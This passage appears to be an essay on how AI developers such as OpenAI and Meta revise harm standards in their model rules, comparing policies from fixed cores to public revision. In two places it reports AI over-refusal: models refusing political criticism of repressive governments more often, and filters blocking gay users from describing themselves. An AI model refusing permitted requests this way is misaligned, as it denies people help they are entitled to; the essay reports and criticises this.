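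OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and showing care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, while care includes following relevant social and professional norms. By this description, a change in manners should affect how the model treats people more readily than what it refuses. Someone still has to decide whose norms are relevant when users disagree.

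The new layout alone doesn't show that OpenAI's idea of harm has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the February 2025 version, the model was already supposed to describe the main perspectives on most moral questions without taking sides, but to state plainly that violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

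Both companies keep the final decision. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says that OpenAI revises the Model Spec as it receives feedback and finds new cases. OpenAI also wants the public to help shape AI. Public comments can expose a bad rule, but the people who read and respond to such documents are unlikely to be representative of ChatGPT's users.

### Policies for updating a harm standard

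A developer can combine several policies, and each gives the decision to someone different.

| Policy | Who decides | Effect on a proposed narrowing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core, revisable edge | The developer fixes the core; staff and raters revise the rest | Impossible in the core, open to argument at the edge | The core contains a mistake, or grows until little can change |
| Delayed updating | The developer sets the waiting period | Same delay as for an expansion | People suffer from a new harm or a bad rule in the meantime |
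| Higher bar of evidence | Whoever reviews the evidence | Needs evidence that removing the rule is safe | Old rules survive although nobody ever justified them |
| Variation by place or user | Governments, business customers or users, within the developer's limits | Applies only where they choose it | Local majorities or repressive governments remove protections |
| Public revision | The developer, after hearing comments | Published reasons before the change | Organised groups dominate, or the company ignores the comments |

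A fixed core of rules suits severe harms that the developer can describe concretely, such as help with mass killing or the sexual abuse of children. Few groups dispute that these are harmful, and loosening the rules against them by mistake could do irreversible damage. That risk provides the separate defence that a one-way rule needs. The case for a fixed core weakens as the core grows. A developer who included every current rule on insults would be fixing one year's norms in place.

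Waiting for a second yearly test to confirm a shift in opinion makes developers less likely to update a model because of a chance result. If opinion hasn't changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly show a shift about one year in 20. Two independent tests would both show a shift in the same direction only about once in 800 tries. In practice the samples may share a bias, which would make matching false alarms more common. Developers who train models on written rules can revise them fairly cheaply, so they should base the length of the delay on the harm of acting too early or too late, not on the cost of retraining.

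A higher bar of evidence for changing a standard is harder to apply fairly, because it treats the existing standard as correct. Suppose a rule against jokes about religion dates from 2023 and is based on one panel's dislike of them. Asking critics to prove that the jokes are harmless would give the panel's opinion more weight than it deserves. The developer should ask for evidence on both sides, and send an old rule for review if nobody can find the reason for it.

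Letting norms vary works best for manners. A comedy app and a school could reasonably set different limits on swearing, and the same joke may be affectionate in one country and insulting in another. But the Oversight Board found that models already refused requests for political criticism more often when the target was a repressive government, and letting each government set the rules would make that worse. Letting each user set them has a different weakness, because a person who wants help humiliating a colleague will choose the loosest setting without the colleague having any say.

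Revising the rules publicly makes these conflicts visible, though it can't settle them. A useful notice would state the old and new rules, the reason for the change, how many legitimate requests it affects, and what evidence would justify reversing it. Publishing the notice before retraining would let people object if they expect the change to lead to abuse or refusals that harm them.

The most defensible approach is to keep a small core of norms fixed and accept changes outside it only if they persist across two yearly samples, come with written reasons and go through public review. The same conditions should apply whether a change expands or narrows what counts as harm. A developer also needs a faster route for cases where delay would clearly hurt people, such as a new form of blackmail or a filter that blocks gay users from describing themselves. Each emergency rule should have a review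 date so that it doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

Under this policy, the rule against single public insults could be accepted if the shift in opinion lasted and raters' reasons proved sound. The grounds Meta gave for its change on mental illness would not be enough, because evidence of how people talk doesn't show how that talk affects the people it targets. A chatbot could still explain the belief, its history and the arguments over it without writing the insult for someone to send. OpenAI would have to justify its loosening rule by rule, naming each restriction it considered arbitrary and showing what users had lost because of it.
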